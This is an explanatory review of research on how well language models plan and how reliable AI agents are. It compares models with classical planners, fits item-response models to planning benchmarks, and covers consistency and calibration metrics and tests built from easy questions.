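GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, solved none. Models have improved greatly since then, and some of their valid plans had more than 500 actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 over the best planner is less certain. It could easily be due to chance, because each model had only one attempt per task and the two systems are good at different tasks.

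The planners also need far fewer computing resources. LAMA ran with eight gigabytes of ordinary memory, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs an estimated 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. The GPT-5 experiments cost only about $100.

### What the totals hide

GPT-5 and LAMA solved almost the same number of tasks in total, but their results differed greatly by domain. The table also shows how obfuscation affected GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each domain has 45 tasks.

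| Domain | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches for children, some with allergies) | 18 | 38 | 33 | 38 | 25 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Miconic (carrying passengers in a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
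| Sokoban | 21 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Spanner | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 27 |
| **Total** | **204** | **205** | **152** | **155** | **146** |

GPT-5 solved 83 tasks in Childsnack and Spanner combined, compared with LAMA's 33, but it solved 122 in the other six domains, compared with LAMA's 171. Gemini 3.1 Pro also beat the planners on Childsnack and Spanner but solved only 16 Rovers tasks, compared with LAMA's 34. A different selection of domains could have put either side clearly ahead, so the claim that language models now match planners is specific to this mix of domains.

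The totals also hide how much the effect of obfuscating names varied between domains. Gemini 2.5 Pro's total fell by only nine, but its score fell by 14 in Miconic and 13 in Childsnack, and rose by nine in Spanner and seven in Blocksworld. Someone who had tested it only on Blocksworld might have concluded that random names help. The model also used many more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks.

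Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised some of the obfuscated domains from their structure alone, and might then have used prior knowledge of them. But with obfuscation it solved seven fewer tasks both in the domains it recognised (97, down from 104) and in those it didn't (134, down from 141), so recognition is unlikely to be the main reason for its good results.

### Recipes in place of search

In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often began by moving every block to the table, and most of the other domains have a comparable method. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) describes a system that learns one program for each domain. In nine of the ten domains of the 2023 Learning Track, all except Sokoban, these programs solved all 810 tasks without ever backtracking. The eight domains that Corrêa and colleagues used come from the same track, so Sokoban is the only one of them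 that seems to require search.

This is common in planning competitions. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011) notes that the fast methods for 20 earlier competition domains are trivial and mostly handle one part of the goal at a time.

Classical planners struggle with such tasks partly because of how the organisers designed them. According to *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026), the Learning Track strains general-purpose planners by greatly increasing the number of objects and possible actions. A planner without a general method has to examine a huge number of options, while a model that works out such a method from the rules can ignore most of them. In Spanner, the model only has to realise that the worker should take every spanner. Working out a general method from the rules is a valuable skill, but it differs from searching among options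 when no such method is available.

The most likely reason for the low scores on Rovers is the amount of information a model has to track at each step. A Rovers task can involve 29 vehicles that move separately, collect samples, take pictures and transmit data, whereas Miconic has a single lift. Search explains little of the low scores, since a program that never backtracks can also solve the Rovers tasks. Plan length is not a sufficient explanation either, because GPT-5 did much better on Miconic, where LAMA's longest plan was 1,438 actions, compared with 1,194 for Rovers.

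In Sokoban, GPT-5 solved 15 tasks with normal names but only seven with obfuscated names. The planner LAMA solved 21, fewer than half of the tasks, so Sokoban is hard for planners as well.

### Shortest plans

Because any valid plan counted, the comparison does not show how well models find shortest plans. Recipes are much less useful for that.

Classical planners usually find shortest plans with A* search. For each state, A* adds the number of actions taken so far to the heuristic's estimate of how many remain, then continues from the state with the lowest total. If the heuristic never overestimates, the first complete plan A* selects is a shortest one, because every alternative would need at least as many actions.

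*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) gives a heuristic of this kind for Miconic. Each waiting passenger has to board and leave the lift, each passenger on board has to leave, and the lift has to visit every floor where someone is waiting or wants to get off. With two people waiting, one on board and four other floors to visit, the remaining plan must have at least 2 × 2 + 1 + 4 = 9 actions.

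Even with good heuristics, finding shortest plans is hard. Scorpion, a leading planner for this purpose, solved only 221 of 900 Learning Track tasks.

#### Models working alone

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro tracks the theoretical optimum with near-perfect precision, but their detailed results are more mixed. The model found a shortest plan for 16 of 33 Blocksworld problems that were larger in every respect, 13 of 48 with very tall towers, and 9 of 43 with many goal blocks. Each tower in these problems contained at most one goal block, so a solver could find a shortest plan by clearing the blocks above each goal block and then stacking the goal blocks in order. When each tower contained two goal blocks and the order of moves mattered more, the model found a valid plan for 18 of 50 problems and a shortest plan for 5.

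Classical planners did worse in most of these tests, but they had only 60 seconds per problem. That is too little time to show that the model is generally better at finding shortest plans.

In October 2026, Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, asked newer models for shortest solutions to 4 × 4 sliding puzzles. The shortest solutions had between 10 and 40 moves. Each model tried 320 puzzles three times, without tools:

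| Model | Reached the goal | Found a shortest plan | Average extra moves when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 28.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% | 30.5 |

Models have become far better at reaching the goal. In 2025, GPT-5 solved at most 30% of the smaller 8-puzzles, whereas the best three models now solve every puzzle that needs 50 or 60 moves. They remain much weaker at solving puzzles efficiently, and on these they used between 71 and 99 extra moves on average.

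These puzzles were also easier than ordinary sliding puzzles, because Cheng and Ling chose positions with a solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place. The shortest solution to an ordinary puzzle often requires moving a tile away from its place, so models would probably find fewer shortest plans for those.

The best models can't yet find a valid plan for every kind of puzzle. In *MindTopo* (2026), a set of topological puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 49.8% on planning overall. On the easy level it scored 81.9%, compared with 99.9% for people.

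#### Models writing heuristics

A model that is poor at finding shortest plans itself can still help a planner find them. Pereira and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write a heuristic for each of 13 domains, together with a proof in Lean that the heuristic never overestimates the distance to the goal. The model could test and revise its work, and Lean checked the final proofs. With these heuristics, A* solved 281 of the 900 Learning Track tasks, 60 more than the planner Scorpion. In three new domains, not public before the experiments, A* solved 67 of 270 tasks and Scorpion solved 51.

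GPT-5.6 Sol found no shortest plans in 960 attempts at sliding puzzles, but it succeeded in writing heuristics for a planner. That success depended on understanding what makes a domain difficult, while the planner did the search.

### Scheduling satellites

A PDDL file gives the solver a complete list of possible actions, but real planning problems rarely come with one. In *AstroReason-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on more realistic satellite scheduling problems. The models worked as agents that could query a simulator and write Python programs. Each agent had up to two hours per case and attempted five cases of each task.

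| Task | Measure | Best conventional method | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the antennas of the Deep Space Network | Unmet share of requested time (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Observing sites repeatedly | Average gap between observations (lower is better) | 13.65 hours | 18.83 hours |
| Photographing whole regions | Area covered | 3% | 11% |
| Taking pairs of images for 3D models | Targets completed | 0% | 18% |
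| Linking distant ground stations | Time with a connection | 0% | 7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents perform substantially worse than specialised solvers. This held for the first two tasks, which reward a systematic search through many combinations. On the other three, the agents did slightly better than the solvers, though every method did badly.

These results are weak evidence of how today's best agents would compare with a well-tuned solver. For every task except antenna sharing, the researchers wrote the conventional programs themselves, did not tune them carefully, and stopped them after about 20 minutes. The best antenna solver came from earlier work, in which such solutions took about 20 hours to compute. Most of the agents used smaller, cheaper models, and all of them predate the models in the sliding-puzzle test.

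A signal between ground stations on different continents has to pass through several satellites. Most agents instead looked for one satellite that both stations could see at the same time, which the curvature of the Earth usually makes impossible. When DeepSeek V3.2 found none, it concluded that the task was infeasible. Only the agent using Kat Coder Pro planned a chain of satellites, and it established a connection in two of its five cases.

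In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to photograph a region using satellites. It chose strips of ground before checking where the satellites would fly, and it covered none of the area. The researchers then made it plan first and told it to think about how to divide the region. This time it aligned the strips with the satellites' paths and covered 8%.

In both cases the agent went wrong before it began to search, because it had considered the wrong kind of action. A faster or deeper search through single satellites would not have found a chain. PDDL tests can't reveal this weakness, since the domain file already specifies which actions to consider.

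## Whether planning is one ability or several

A test that scores whole plans, like the one by Corrêa and colleagues, shows that a model failed but not why. The model may have chosen an illegal action, lost track of the state or missed a dead end. These failures could all come from weakness in one underlying planning ability, with some tasks harder than others. If so, a score on one family of planning tasks is a fair guide to other families, as long as we know how difficult they are. If planning is several abilities, the score is a guide only to families that need the same ones.

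### Eight questions that a planner has to answer

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) divides planning into eight kinds of question that classical planners have to answer as they work. The examples here come from a domain in which a ferry carries cars between two ports, one car at a time. The last column gives the scores of o1-preview, the best reasoning model tested.

| Kind | Question | Example of a correct answer | o1-preview |
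|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Which actions are possible now? | With car 2 on board at port 0: unload car 2, or sail to port 1 | 44% |
| Progression | What does this action change? | Unloading car 2 at port 1 leaves the ferry empty and the car at port 1 | 89% |
| Reachability | Which fact can never become true? | None | 66% |
| Action reachability | Which action can never become possible? | Sailing from port 0 to port 0 | 12% |
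| Validation | Which action in this plan is the first to break the rules? | Loading car 2 when it is already on board | 26% |
| Justification | Which action, or two actions in a row, can this plan do without? | Sailing across and straight back | 46% |
| Landmarks | What must become true at some point in every plan? | Car 4, which has to cross, is on board | 56% |
| Next action | Which action brings the goal closer? | Loading a car that has to cross | 80% |

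The full test has 1,040 questions, ten of each kind in each of 13 domains. Models have to produce the answers themselves, and a program checks them. For example, if a model answers that an action can never become possible, the program can use a classical planner to look for a way to make it possible.

Kokel and colleagues tested 15 models, and most scored below 65% on most of the eight kinds of question. They concluded that even the best models were very far from planning reliably. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. The test probably understates what some of them could do, because most could write only 1,000 tokens per answer, which is very little for a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3, a related model without reasoning training, on six of the eight kinds. When o1-preview gave a wrong answer to a validation question, it was off by one position 86% of the time.

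Action reachability was the hardest kind of question for almost every model, and the few correct answers were mostly easy. Of o1-preview's 16 correct answers, nine were "none" and four relied on the fact that a block can't be stacked on or unstacked from itself.

### Item response theory

Uneven scores across planning tasks don't show that planning is several abilities, because the tasks may differ only in difficulty. To test whether difficulty alone explains the scores, researchers use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions together.

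In the simplest version, each test-taker has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty b, both on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance rises to 88% if ability is two units higher than difficulty and falls to 12% if ability is two units lower. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table of right and wrong answers most probable, so nobody has to decide in advance which questions are hard.

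This version assumes that a more able test-taker does better on every question. Suppose one model scores 90% on applicability questions and 20% on reachability questions, while another scores 50% and 60%. Each model beats the other on one kind of question, so no single ability scale can fit both results. Unless chance explains the results, the models must differ in more than one ability.

### Two ways to combine abilities

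Suppose a question involves two abilities, θ₁ for judging actions and θ₂ for enumerating what is reachable. In a compensatory formula, strength in one offsets weakness in the other:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d)

Here d is the overall difficulty of the question. In a non-compensatory formula, the question has a separate difficulty for each ability, and the test-taker needs both:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

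For example, a model might have a 0.95 chance of judging the actions in a question correctly and a 0.30 chance of doing the enumeration correctly. If a correct answer requires both, the model's chance of giving one is 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29.

For the compensatory formula, we convert each chance into the difference between ability and difficulty using ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives 2.94 for judging actions and −0.85 for enumeration. If d is the sum of the two difficulties, these differences add up to about 2.10, so the formula gives σ(2.10), or about 0.89.

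The two formulas also predict different gains from further training. If the model's chance of judging the actions correctly rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the compensatory formula predicts a 98% success rate, while the non-compensatory formula predicts only 30% because enumeration still limits the model.

### Evidence for two abilities

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, fitted such formulas to answers from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, whose weights anyone can download. They tested the models on the 1,040 questions of ACPBench Hard in three ways: asking for a direct answer, asking for a chain of thought, and providing files for listing states to explore, states already visited and dead ends. Each pairing of a model with a prompting method counted as one test-taker, so the nine models used to compare formulas made 27 test-takers.

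| Formula | Held-out answers predicted correctly | AIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 84.7% | 21,245 |
| Two abilities, compensatory | 84.7% | 23,033 |
| Two abilities, both needed | 86.1% | 20,978 |
| Four abilities, both needed at once like the two | 86.3% | 24,773 |

AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises each extra estimated quantity, favours two abilities that are both needed. Applicability, progression and validation questions mainly tested the ability to judge actions, while reachability, action reachability and landmark questions mainly tested enumeration.

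The evidence that there is more than one ability is stronger than the evidence that both are needed. The compensatory formula that Huang and colleagues used includes the two abilities only as the sum θ₁ + θ₂. Because that sum is a single number for each test-taker, the formula is equivalent to the one-ability version and could hardly have done better than it. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) sets out the usual compensatory formula, which gives each ability a weight that varies from question to question. Huang and colleagues did not test this formula, which can describe a model that is good at applicability and bad at reachability.

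Another of their measures, BIC, penalises complexity more heavily as the number of observations grows. Their published BIC values also favour two abilities, but those values correspond to nine test-takers. With 27, BIC would favour one. AIC and the held-out answers still favour two, though the gain in held-out accuracy is small.

Formulas in which every ability is needed are also hard to fit. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018) reports an attempt to fit one to results from a physics test, but the calculation did not converge.

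### What improves with size and written reasoning

Larger models and models that wrote a chain of thought were much better at judging actions. Huang and colleagues estimated that a chain of thought raised the log-odds of success by 1.81, enough to turn a 50% chance into 86%. For enumeration, the estimate was −0.39, and model size made almost no difference. Keeping lists in files didn't help either.

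Larger models may still have been better at reachability questions. Qwen3.5 27B solved 56.9% of them with a chain of thought, compared with an overall average of 29%. Reachability questions also require judging actions, and the fitted formula attributes the improvement to that skill. Almost every test-taker failed nearly every action reachability question, so those questions do little to distinguish stronger test-takers from weaker ones.

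### Supplying the enumeration

The statistics separate two abilities but don't say what they are. To check that one of them really is enumeration, Huang and colleagues did the enumerating for the model. They used a classical planner to work out which facts or actions were reachable, and they put the list in the prompt. In a separate test, the model wrote a program to do the enumeration, and a computer ran it. These are the results for Qwen3.5 27B:

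| Kind of question | Chain of thought only | Correct list supplied | Model's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 56.9% | 70.0% | 35.4% |
| Landmarks | 53.8% | 52.3% | 22.3% |
| Action reachability | 6.9% | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| Progression | 76.2% | 74.6% | 13.1% |

The improvement on reachability came from the content of the list, since irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. A list with false entries lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points. A correct but incomplete list lowered it from 55.4% to 36.9%, presumably because the model treated the missing facts as unreachable. A complete list also raised Gemma 4 12B's accuracy on reachability from 46.9% to 66.2%.

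The other results fit the interpretation less well. Landmark scores did not improve, but this is unsurprising because a list of reachable facts does not show which of them must hold at some point in every plan. For action reachability, however, the model only had to name an action that was not on the list, and it succeeded just 10% of the time. The researchers shortened very long lists, which may have removed some of the information. Even so, the score should have risen much further if enumeration had been the main obstacle.

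The model's own programs did even worse on progression, which needs no enumeration, so their failure is weak evidence about enumeration in particular. Most errors came from programs that described the problem incorrectly, much like the incorrect PDDL translations in earlier experiments. When a program enumerated the states correctly, the final answer was always right.

### How the answer format changes the score

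The same kinds of question also exist in yes/no and multiple-choice form, which makes them look much easier. For example, a model can be asked whether a particular action could ever become possible, instead of having to name one that could not. Huang and colleagues measured the difference:

| Kind of question | Model produces the answer | Yes/no | Yes/no, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
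| Validation | 45.5% | 71.3% | 42.6% |
| Progression | 46.0% | 85.3% | 70.6% |
| Reachability | 29.1% | 75.2% | 50.4% |
| Landmarks | 24.5% | 76.8% | 53.6% |
| Applicability | 15.5% | 81.7% | 63.4% |
| Action reachability | 2.9% | 62.5% | 25.0% |

On action reachability, accuracy was about 63% with yes/no questions but only 3% when the model had to produce the answer. Part of this difference comes from lucky guesses. A model that knows the answer to a share k of yes/no questions and guesses the rest will score k + (1 − k)/2 on average, so k is twice the score minus one. The last column applies this correction, which removes the whole gap for validation but leaves a large one for the other kinds.

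Part of the remaining gap exists because a yes/no question about applicability concerns one action, while the open version requires a complete list of possible actions. A model that judges each action correctly 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. When Kokel and colleagues gave partial credit for incomplete lists, o1-preview's applicability score rose from 44% to 57%.

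Huang and colleagues point out that the gap between formats is widest for the questions that demand the most enumeration. But they estimated that demand from the open answers, so a kind of question with a very low open score will tend to have both a high estimated demand and a wide gap. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that enumeration causes the gap.

The format can even affect whether a new model looks better than an old one. In *ACPBench*, an earlier test with only yes/no and multiple-choice questions, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o1 made large gains on multiple choice but no notable progress on yes/no questions. Open questions are a better test of how well an agent will choose its own actions, because the agent won't be given a short list that contains the right one.

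### How this fits with the success of frontier models

The models that Huang and colleagues tested had at most 27 billion parameters (adjustable weights), whereas much stronger models rival classical planners at finding valid plans. All the questions came from one benchmark, whose designers had already divided planning into separate kinds of question. That division may have influenced which abilities Huang and colleagues identified in their statistical analysis.

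One possible explanation is that finding a plan takes little enumeration. A planner needs only one route to the goal, whereas showing that an action can never become possible means ruling out every route. Most of the domains in the comparison with classical planners can also be solved with a simple procedure. A model could therefore do very well there and still be poor at recognising impossible tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found this weakness in systems built on older or smaller models such as GPT-4o. The systems recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts, although they wrongly gave up on a solvable task only once in 1,440.

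Frontier models may also have become much better at enumeration. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), a test with pictures of mazes, GPT-5.4 without reasoning answered that 25 of 28 impossible mazes were solvable. With a medium amount of reasoning, it made this mistake on only six.

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tested enumeration more directly, using Petri nets. A Petri net is a set of places that hold counters, with rules that remove counters from some places and add them to others. One task was to count the different arrangements of counters that could arise within three moves. On the hardest level, Gemma 4 31B was right 0.2% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol was right 12.8% of the time at medium reasoning effort and 86.2% at its highest setting. Another task, close to action reachability in yes/no form, was to decide whether a particular rule could ever apply. GPT-5.6 Sol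 scored 55% at medium effort, little better than guessing, and 91% at the highest. So written reasoning does seem to improve enumeration in the strongest models, contrary to the earlier finding.

The same test also provides good evidence that frontier models differ in more than one ability. These are scores on the hardest level at high reasoning effort, with 400 questions per task:

| Task | Claude Opus 5 | Grok 4.6 |
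|---|---|---|
| Count every arrangement reachable within three moves | 82.0% | 22.8% |
| Find the fewest moves that put enough counters in a given place | 46.5% | 76.8% |

Each model is far ahead on one task and far behind on the other, so a single scale of ability can't explain these results. Both tasks require applying the rules correctly, but counting also requires covering every branch, while the other task requires following a long path to a target. A general ability still accounts for most of the differences between models. Koussios and colleagues found that the single factor that best summarised performance on all the tasks explained 91.7% of the variation on the easy level and 78.9% on the hard level. A model's overall strength is therefore a less reliable guide to its performance on particular tasks as the tasks get harder.

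### A test that would decide

Corrêa and colleagues tested whole plans but not the separate abilities, and Koussios and colleagues did not ask for whole plans. To find out whether planning depends on enumeration, researchers would have to give the same frontier models both kinds of task in the same domains, with generous token limits. Some domains should have a simple recipe, like Spanner, and others should have dead ends that are hard to spot, like Sokoban. Each model would answer open questions about actions and reachability, and write plans for a set of tasks, some of them impossible. The study should include many different models, because running one model at three levels of effort produces three very similar test subjects.

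If planning is one ability, a model's score on the questions about actions should predict its success with whole plans, and its reachability score should add little to that prediction. If enumeration is a separate ability, two models that judge actions equally well but differ in reachability should do about equally well in Spanner, but in Sokoban the model with the lower reachability score should do worse and more often write plans for impossible tasks. Giving that model a correct list of dead ends should then close most of the gap.

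The models that judge actions almost perfectly but do poorly on reachability would show whether strength in one ability can offset weakness in the other. It can if they still solve most of the Sokoban tasks. If their success rate stays low however well they judge actions, the tasks require both abilities.

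## Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

An agent's accuracy doesn't show whether it fails the same tasks every time, whether it can tell when it has failed, or how much harm its failures do. Researchers have developed separate measures for each.

### Two agents with the same score

The two agents from the earlier example both score 80%, here on ten tasks each. The steady agent always solves the same eight tasks, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

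Repeated attempts reveal the difference. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

Testers calculate these figures for each task and then average them. Another measure, outcome consistency, averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. This term is 1 for a task that the agent always solves or always fails, and 0 for a task that it solves half the time.

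| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@4 | 0.80 | 1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.998 |
| pass^4 | 0.80 | 0.8⁴ = 0.41 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36 |

When a validator checks the results, the erratic agent is better, because it solves almost every task within four attempts and the validator discards the failures. For the same reason, pass@k suits systems like those that produced the computer-checked proofs of 2026. Without a validator, pass^k matters more, and the steady agent is better.

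Outcome consistency means little without accuracy, since an agent that fails every task also scores 1. Average accuracy sets a minimum for outcome consistency, which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.81 at 95%.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University built a wider set of measures in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and other systems where failures can kill people, and found four concerns that kept recurring. They turned these into 12 measures for AI agents. The main one for each concern is:

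| Concern | What it covers | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with changed conditions | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

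In the formula for predictability, c is the agent's stated confidence in a result, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the result was right and 0 if it was wrong. The average of (c − y)² is the Brier score.

The robustness measure applies to three kinds of change: new wording for the same request, faults such as a search tool that stops responding, and harmless format changes, such as a database returning its columns in a new order. If rewording lowers an agent's accuracy from 80% to 72%, its robustness to wording is 0.9. To assess consistency, Rabanser and colleagues measure whether an agent succeeds or fails consistently across runs, whether it takes similar actions, whether it takes them in the same order, and how much its costs vary.

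The severity of a violation is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits medium violations on 10% of tasks therefore gets the same safety score, 0.95, as one that commits the most severe violations on 5%, though few airlines would consider the two equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide rare disasters, but their safety score is itself an average, so it has a milder form of the same problem.

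### Calibration and discrimination

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual success rates. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

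An agent can have one without the other. Suppose two agents both get 80% of tasks right. One always reports 80% confidence, while the other reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Here, the calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate:

| Agent's stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | 1 − Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
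| 95% when right, 30% when wrong | 0.90 | 1 | 0.98 |

The agent that always reports 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check. The other agent is slightly miscalibrated but far more useful, because a user can accept everything above 50% and review the rest.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted two kinds of task:

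- GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding and combining information from websites and files.
- In τ-bench, the agent handles customers' requests to an airline and can change bookings or issue refunds. Another team had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26.

Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also wrote five paraphrases of each task with GPT-4o, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the format of data and tools. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. A language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

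Over these two years, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little. Among the separate measures, calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules. When agents did break a rule on τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Most models already handled tool failures and format changes well. They differed much more in how they responded to paraphrases, which resembles the earlier results on altered mathematics problems.

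Outcome consistency remained low, so agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They usually chose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. Another likely reason is that weak models fail hard tasks every time, which counts as consistent.

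The overall score rose slowly partly because of how the researchers constructed it. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the score. The score also penalises an agent for reaching the right answer by a different route each time, which many users wouldn't mind. Measures that were already near their maximum had little room to rise, and the score excludes safety, which did improve. The individual measures are therefore a better guide to what has changed than the overall trend.

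### Trends that differ between the benchmarks

Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. The contrast is sharpest for discrimination, which is how well a model assigns higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. Discrimination generally improved in recent models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors.

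A reliability trend can fail to transfer to other tasks even when the models are the same, as they were on τ-bench and GAIA. Suppose a company sees the trend on τ-bench and lets its agents work alone, passing a case to a person only when the agents' confidence is low. That policy might work for airline bookings. If the company then applied it to research tasks like those in GAIA, more of the wrong answers would come with high confidence, and nobody would review them.

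Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the structured tasks in τ-bench make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail. They note that other factors could also contribute. The scaffold may be one, since the agents used different software on the two benchmarks. Chance may be another, since an agent with 80% accuracy fails only about five of the 26 airline tasks on each run, so its discrimination score is based on very few failures.

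The quality of the answer key also affects these measures. When the researchers compared all 50 airline tasks with the 26 sound ones, almost every agent looked more predictable on the smaller set, and calibration improved most. An agent that solves a task and says so confidently will look overconfident if the official answer is wrong.

### Whether better models make these measures unnecessary

The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and a language model judged safety. Its authors acknowledge that other researchers could reasonably choose different measures. They turned off random token sampling where they could, so agents may be less consistent in normal use. They could not do this for reasoning models, which kept their default settings, so comparisons between older and newer models may understate how much consistency has improved.

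A more fundamental objection is that models will become reliable anyway as they improve. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can safely report 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep creating harder tasks. As long as models make mistakes, two with the same accuracy can differ in how easy their failures are to anticipate.

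The objection has some force for consistency, because high accuracy leaves little room for variation between runs, but it has less force for the other measures. A customer service agent with 99% accuracy that handles 1,000 requests a day still fails on ten of them. Its operator needs to know whether the agent flags those failures, and whether they are misspelt names or refunds to the wrong person. How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the output first. The researchers point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be a useful assistant when its work is checked, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

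### Humanity's First Exam

Newer models have come much closer to perfect accuracy on easy questions, so these questions are a good test of the objection. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model is shown a neon sign and has to name the colour of the third letter of each word.

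The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. The strictest measure, family pass^4, requires a model to answer all four questions correctly on all four attempts, or 16 out of 16. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the models worked without web search or code.

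The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. These are some of the scores that Faisal lists for individual models:

| Model | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |

Scores on the stricter measure are lower partly because 16 right answers in a row are harder to get than one. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right on a single try. If its mistakes had been spread evenly and at random over all the questions, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It got all 16 right in 92.4% of families, so its mistakes must cluster in relatively few of them. In that respect it is closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one, which helps users who can find out what those families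 have in common.

The results partly support the objection. The best five models differed by about two percentage points on a single try and by 12 points on family pass^4. Much of the 12-point gap would follow from the difference in single-try error rates alone, since an error rate of 4% is twice an error rate of 2%. Near the top of the scale, comparing error rates therefore shows much of the difference that average accuracy obscures.

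#### How the questions were chosen

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure looked absurd for such a capable system. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, where the failure rate is probably much lower.

This selection also makes claims of progress harder to interpret. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over the previous six months. Some of the progress may be real, but the researchers chose the questions in May and June 2026 because models had failed them. A model that failed a question by chance would probably do better on a second attempt without having improved.

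The questions are not trivial for people either. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models averaged higher. Their failures are troublesome because people wouldn't expect them and so may not think to check.

#### Failures of vision

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Mistakes about positions, directions or paths in a picture made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. Longer reasoning improved results far less on visual questions than on text and symbolic ones. This makes sense if the model misreads the picture at the start, because longer reasoning can correct an arithmetic slip but may only build on a wrong count of objects.

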